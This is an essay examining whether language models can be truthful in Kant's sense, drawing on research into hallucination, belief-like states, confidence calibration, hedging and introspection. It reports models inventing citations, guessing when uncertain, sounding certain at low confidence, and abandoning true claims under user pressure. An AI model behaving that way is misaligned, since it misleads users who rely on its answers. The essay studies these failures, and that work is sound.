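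They also tried training the model on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including about a quarter whose answers it was unlikely to know. Its accuracy fell to 87.7 per cent on a separate set of a thousand questions, all of which it had previously answered correctly. They suspect that forcing a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. If that is right, developers can cause confabulation while trying to make a model more knowledgeable.

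Kalai and colleagues put much of the responsibility on the benchmarks. They tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, but lowered plain accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who adopted the safeguard would fall behind on any leaderboard that ranked models by accuracy. The safeguard helped at every penalty they tried, including zero, when they stated the scoring rule in the question and had the model choose the better of its two answers where declining was pointless.

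This explains why developers might tolerate guessing, but it is only a partial excuse. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming shared benchmarks is convenient for companies that choose their own training goals and which scores to advertise. Still, the evidence for the mechanism is good, and OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini, whose frequent refusals to answer lowered its score on plain accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. OpenAI therefore cannot easily describe its own chatbot's confabulations as unavoidable errors.

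Evans and colleagues see a need for rules about *indirect* responsibility, because nobody can hold an AI system to account as they would an employee. A company might be liable for its chatbot's negligent falsehoods even if no employee knew of any particular one. This approach seems right for the student's case. The developers did not lie to her, because they never told her that the article existed, but they were negligent if they ignored tests that showed how often the chatbot invented citations. The chatbot could have lied to her only if it had an assent that it could misreport.

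## Whether a language model has an assent to report

A speaker must have an assent to misreport it, and must also have some access to it to report it truthfully. Kant assumed that people have both. With a language model, we have to ask whether it holds anything to be true, whether it carries a usable signal of how likely it is to be right, and whether its words report that signal. The answers can differ. For example, the sensor in a petrol tank carries a usable signal but doesn't hold anything to be true, and if the dashboard needle sticks, the driver doesn't get the signal.

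### Whether a model holds anything true

Some philosophers think that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model to judge 500 cases in each of three fields: whether a patient might have chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher.

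Models answered sixteen questions about each case. For some they gave a probability, for some they made a decision, and for others they accepted or refused a bet at stated odds. If a model has something like a degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1 should account for all sixteen answers, but no single number will fit them if they come from unrelated habits. For example, a model that puts a patient's risk at 80 per cent should also recommend a test and accept a bet at even odds.

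Smolin and Wilder inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the remaining answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted their method on two of the fields and tested it on the third. Weaker models were less consistent and, rather like Kant's man with the ducats, often needed more confidence to act when the researchers presented the decision as a bet.

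This is good evidence that capable models have states that work like beliefs, at least in decisions of this kind. It also supports Ren and colleagues' assumption in MASK that neutral questions can reveal what a model believes. Whether such states are beliefs depends on what else belief requires, which Smolin and Wilder leave open.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that belief requires fairly little. They think the ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs to chatbots is reasonable unless evidence defeats it, though ascribing conscious experience calls for much more caution. They do not think a chatbot's odd mistakes are enough reason to stop ascribing beliefs to it. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about the Bible. *AI Wellbeing*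 (2025) similarly concludes that many theories of belief allow for beliefs in language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act.

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that current models lack what they would need to hold anything true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only propositions, such as *that Paris is the capital of France*, are true or false.
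2. So a system can represent truth only if it can represent propositions.
3. Language models represent *tokens*, which are words and pieces of words, and nothing inside them corresponds to a proposition.
4. So truth and falsity cannot constrain what they produce in the way that factual speech requires.

In support of step 3, Mácha cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it gave Windhoek as the capital of Namibia. The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the model stored each fact separately, correcting one should not have affected the other. Mácha concludes that a model is not even a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, because a bullshitter understands the standard he ignores.

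Step 3 is the doubtful one. The experiment suggests that facts share storage in a model, but they probably do in a brain too. Someone who learns a neighbour's new phone number may start to get other numbers wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Mácha criticises, thinks that a model's middle layers can help to represent propositions and that training rewards truth, though imperfectly. Yetman (2025) also argues in *Representation in large language models* that models work partly by processing internal representations.

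Researchers can train a separate program, called a *probe*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) point out that probes do this better than chance, but that the activity might not be belief. A probe would also succeed if the model only had wishes and mostly wished for things that happened to be true. They found it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but thought the evidence inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results strengthen the case that models have them, because a wish that a patient were ill would not explain why a model accepts some bets on the illness and refuses others.

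People also have some beliefs that they would not give up even when losing an argument. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for such beliefs in models. They chose five well-established claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, and compared each model's first answer with its later ones as a tester pressed it over twenty turns. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, and got all of them to affirm falsehoods or suspend judgement. Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to sceptical arguments about how a language model could know anything.

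Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims do not work as core beliefs in the models, not that the models have no beliefs. They did not test people in the same conversations. Kant would distinguish two ways a model could give in to a persistent user and say that the Earth was flat. If it still held that the Earth was round, it professed something it did not believe, as Job's friends did. If the pressure had changed what it held, it was faithfully reporting a very bad belief. The transcripts don't show which happened, and the researchers suggest checking whether a model's internal activity concerning the claim changes at the moment it gives in.

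A model's assent may also vary from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Kant's duty can still apply, since it concerns what a speaker holds true at the time, and people change their minds too. But part of what a chatbot holds true may therefore exist only within one conversation.

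### Whether it carries a signal of being right

A model could have beliefs and still have nothing to indicate which of them to trust. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published an early study of this in 2022, and they and others found that one can extract fairly well-calibrated confidence from language models. Keeling and Street describe three ways of measuring such confidence and raise a problem for each:

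| Method | What researchers do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | It may give a different figure next time |
| Consistency | Ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree | The count depends on the model's settings |
| Output probability | See how probable the model makes the word "True" after a claim | The probability belongs to a word, not to the claim |

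Studies of faithful expression usually rely on consistency, but consistency changes with *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "1640" with a probability of 0.6 and "1712" with a probability of 0.4. The probabilities at another temperature *T* come from raising each number to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them, so the probability of "1640" becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. At a temperature of 2 it is 0.55, and near zero the model answers "1640" practically every time.

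It would be odd if a model became more confident of a date because someone had lowered its sampling temperature, which makes its answers vary less. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, typically 1, with no other restrictions on word choice. Even then, they think, nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reveal how confident it is.

Calibrated confidence also may not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Pavel, who told every visitor without looking that he was 60 per cent sure they had a field mushroom, was perfectly calibrated, but his confidence could not help anyone decide which basket to throw away. A more useful signal is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this property *discrimination*. The usual measure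 is the probability that the model was more confident of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and one like Pavel's scores 0.5.

Published scores on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated the effect of such scores on a model that gets 75 per cent of its answers right. With a score of 0.71, the model would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 per cent. The loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

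Those scores come from older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 4 Carbon gave few wrong answers in Artificial Analysis's October 2026 test, which suggests that the best models now discriminate considerably better. However, the test does not show how many of the questions Gemini declined it would have answered correctly.

Yona and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to follow instructions weakens the signal, because it tends to make the model overconfident. Some errors come with no doubt, so even a model that examined itself carefully would have none to report.

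### Whether its words report the signal

In 2024 Gal Yona and others proposed a way to measure faithful expression, which *MetaFaith* (2025) sets out as a formula. Researchers split an answer into assertions and, for each one, compare how decisive the wording sounds with how confident the model is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate confidence from how consistent the model's answers are when the question is repeated. The faithfulness of the whole answer is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

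A chatbot might say flatly that the clock tower stands in the market square and dates from 1640. Both assertions have a decisiveness of 1. When researchers ask ten more times, the chatbot always puts the tower in the square but contradicts the date seven times. Its confidence is 1 for the location and 0.3 for the date, so the answer scores 1 − (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65. If it had said "possibly from 1640", and people rated "possibly" at a decisiveness of 0.4, it would have scored 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95.

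A model that was nearly always confident could do well on this measure without ever hedging. A corrected score, also used in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), groups answers by confidence and weights each group equally. If the groups' confidence levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that never hedged would score only about 0.5. Yona and colleagues (2024) found that leading models were far from faithful and typically sounded sure even when their confidence was low.

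Models may use hedges consistently but in their own way, so that "perhaps" goes with a confidence of 0.9 in one model and 0.4 in another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They calculated a model's average confidence when it used a particular hedge in one set, then compared this with its confidence when it used the same hedge elsewhere.

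Depending on the model, the typical difference was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set and 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other sets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a "probably" that went with a confidence of 0.7 in one subject could easily go with 0.44 or 0.96 in another.

Different hedges also reflected rather similar levels of confidence. Most models' hedges kept roughly the same order of confidence from one set to the next, partly because Liu and Cohan had counted plain statements as a kind of hedge. When they left plain statements out, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Such a model distinguishes plain statements from hedges better than it distinguishes "probably" from "possibly".

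Even a consistent private code would not have satisfied Kant's duty, just as it would not have for Ruth, but a developer could have translated it for users.

Models do better with numbers. When Smolin and Wilder asked the best models for a single probability, it predicted the models' decisions over 90 per cent as well as everything else they had said about the case. The test did not compare the probability with a model's repeated answers. The researchers also asked for the probability, whereas Kant was worried about what people profess when nothing prompts them to examine themselves. Most of what a chatbot tells its users is closer to this unprompted kind of statement.

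Developers can train models to hedge more faithfully. Eikema and colleagues built a collection of faithfully hedged answers and trained a model on it. Yona and colleagues see two problems with this approach. The collection is fixed, but the model's knowledge changes during training, so the model may be trained to say "I'm not sure" about facts it has since learned. It may also pick up a rule of thumb, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. It would then hedge without drawing on its own confidence, much as the parishioner recites his creed without examining whether he believes it.

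### Experiments on introspection

Researchers can test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states by changing a state and checking whether the report changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) applied this test to Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought.

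Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named an injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when it was injected at a suitable strength and location. They reported it before it had affected anything they had written, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant to whether a speaker meant what it said. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it had been the model's own answer. When asked about the word afterwards, Claude Opus 4.1 normally described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. Its response seems to have depended on its earlier state and not only on whether the word fitted. Because Lindsey had chosen the word, the injection also gave the model something like a false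 memory of having intended it.

Lindsey counts a model's report of its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate and the state helps cause it without acting through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. This last requirement comes closest to Kant's view that conscience judges one's own judging. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet it.

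Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that nobody has shown that language models can introspect. They tested four models in ordinary trials, in trials where they injected a concept into the model's internal activity, and in trials where only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported an injection when there was only a suggestive prompt, even after instructions to tell the two apart. The models seem to have detected something unusual without recognising that someone had altered their activity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying its content.

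Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed some threshold. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the right state, but the program would not represent anything about itself. They re-examined earlier experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without any special access to themselves.

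*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes other comparisons, which gave mixed results. In one, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In another, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's answers matched the probabilities it gave the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

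A model can also contain information that it fails to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's internal activity. In a version saved early in training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, no better than guessing. In the released base version, the probe was right 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent. When the researchers disturbed a slightly later layer of the released version, the model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time.

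Rubin and colleagues studied where a disturbance had occurred, not how likely an answer was to be right. But their results show that an outside observer can sometimes read a signal in a model before the model can report it.

### Training models to confess

In December 2025 OpenAI published work on training models to confess their own faults. Yona and colleagues write that the models learned to confess to intentional violations of safety rules, but that this did not carry over to hallucinations. They infer that the models had no internal sign of those errors and so could not report them.

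This fits Kant's distinction between lying and persuasion. The guide who felt sure of "1640" had nothing to confess, whereas the one who knew he was guessing could have said so. Another possible explanation is that training a model to report one kind of fault may not teach it to report another. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess when they are uncertain. If they are right, at least some hallucinations involve doubt that a model could learn to admit.

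### Comparison with "immediate consciousness"

Kant's argument that people cannot misjudge what they hold true was weak, but his claim that they are immediately conscious of it still fits many ordinary cases. Anna, for example, knows without effort that she believes the market closes at six. These experiments found nothing much like that in language models. The best Claude models missed about four in five injections, and OLMo could not report where a disturbance was until long after the probe could find it. If a model can report a confidence signal only after special training, it lacks the immediate awareness Kant describes.

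A report can still count if the speaker had to be trained to make it, as long as the words now depend on the speaker's confidence. Children also have to learn when to say "probably". The contrast with people may also be smaller than Kant thought. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. On that view, the farmer answers a question about his belief by thinking about the bridge, and he needs no inner monitor. Kant would not accept this as a full account, because he thought the farmer must compare what he says with himself as well as with the bridge.

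A model's reports are easier to check than a person's. Nobody else can inspect a person's conscience, so the wife of the man who lent his brother money can only watch what he does with the household budget. A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times from the same starting point and compare the answers with its stated confidence. They can also alter the model's internal state and see whether the report changes. Evans and colleagues thought in 2021 that nobody could easily establish what a machine believes, but these methods have made it easier.

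However, these checks depend on an accurate measure of the confidence a model holds. If the consistency of a model's answers is a poor guide to what it holds true, its words could match that consistency perfectly without reporting its assent. The checks also test only whether a model expresses its confidence faithfully, so a chatbot that invented the same article every time and sounded sure of it would pass.

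### Who owes the duty

One might conclude that the duty does not apply to models at all. Mácha's argument would support this, since a system without propositions has nothing to profess, but the conclusion can also be reached without it. Kant addresses the duty to people who can call themselves to account and could have spoken differently, and a model might have belief-like states without either ability. On this view, an invented citation is a defect, and calling it untruthful makes no sense.

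This view is easy to reconcile with Kant, but it seems to lose a useful distinction. Although chatbots A and B sounded equally sure of their citations, A needs better-founded confidence and B needs wording that matches its confidence. Someone who denies that models have duties can reply that engineers can make this distinction without mentioning duty, just as a mechanic can tell a faulty fuel sensor from a stuck needle.

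Others would apply the duty to models by functional analogy. If belief requires as little as Grzankowski and colleagues think, a model can have something that functions as an assent, and its words should match it. Yona and colleagues take a similar view when they call the faithful expression of uncertainty a form of honesty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an honest model as one that has self-knowledge and faithfully expresses what it knows. This definition roughly matches Kant's second description of formal conscientiousness, which requires people to become aware of their assent and profess no other. His requirement of care also has a rough counterpart in the safeguard that makes a model answer twice and decline if its answers disagree.

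The analogy gives researchers something to test, but it leaves out blame. An accurate petrol gauge also shows its internal state faithfully, but nobody calls it conscientious. People who favour the analogy can accept this omission if they want to know how far to rely on a chatbot's words rather than to judge its character.

The duty could also fall on the people who build and deploy the model, since they have consciences and ordinary beliefs. Kant held that whoever lays down a creed is responsible for the feigned conviction of everyone who repeats it, and a company that trains a chatbot to sound sure is in a similar position. A company that deploys the model may control its sampling temperature and the instructions about tone, and could use them to make uncertain answers sound certain.

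A company can commit the fault Kant describes in its own statements about a chatbot. Suppose it tells a hospital that its chatbot signals when it is unsure, but nobody at the company has ever considered whether they believe this. The company is then professing a conviction that nobody in it is aware of having.

Formal conscientiousness is harder to apply to the article that the chatbot invented for the student, because no developer had any view about whether the article existed. For individual answers, developers owe users something closer to material conscientiousness, the caution that the cook owed to the diner.

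A person could consistently deny that chatbots have duties, use the analogy to decide what to measure, and hold companies responsible for what the measurements show. That seems the most defensible position on current evidence, because it does not require settling whether a model's confidence is really an assent. It would be harder to defend if researchers found a model that represented its own judgements as judgements and reported them on that basis.
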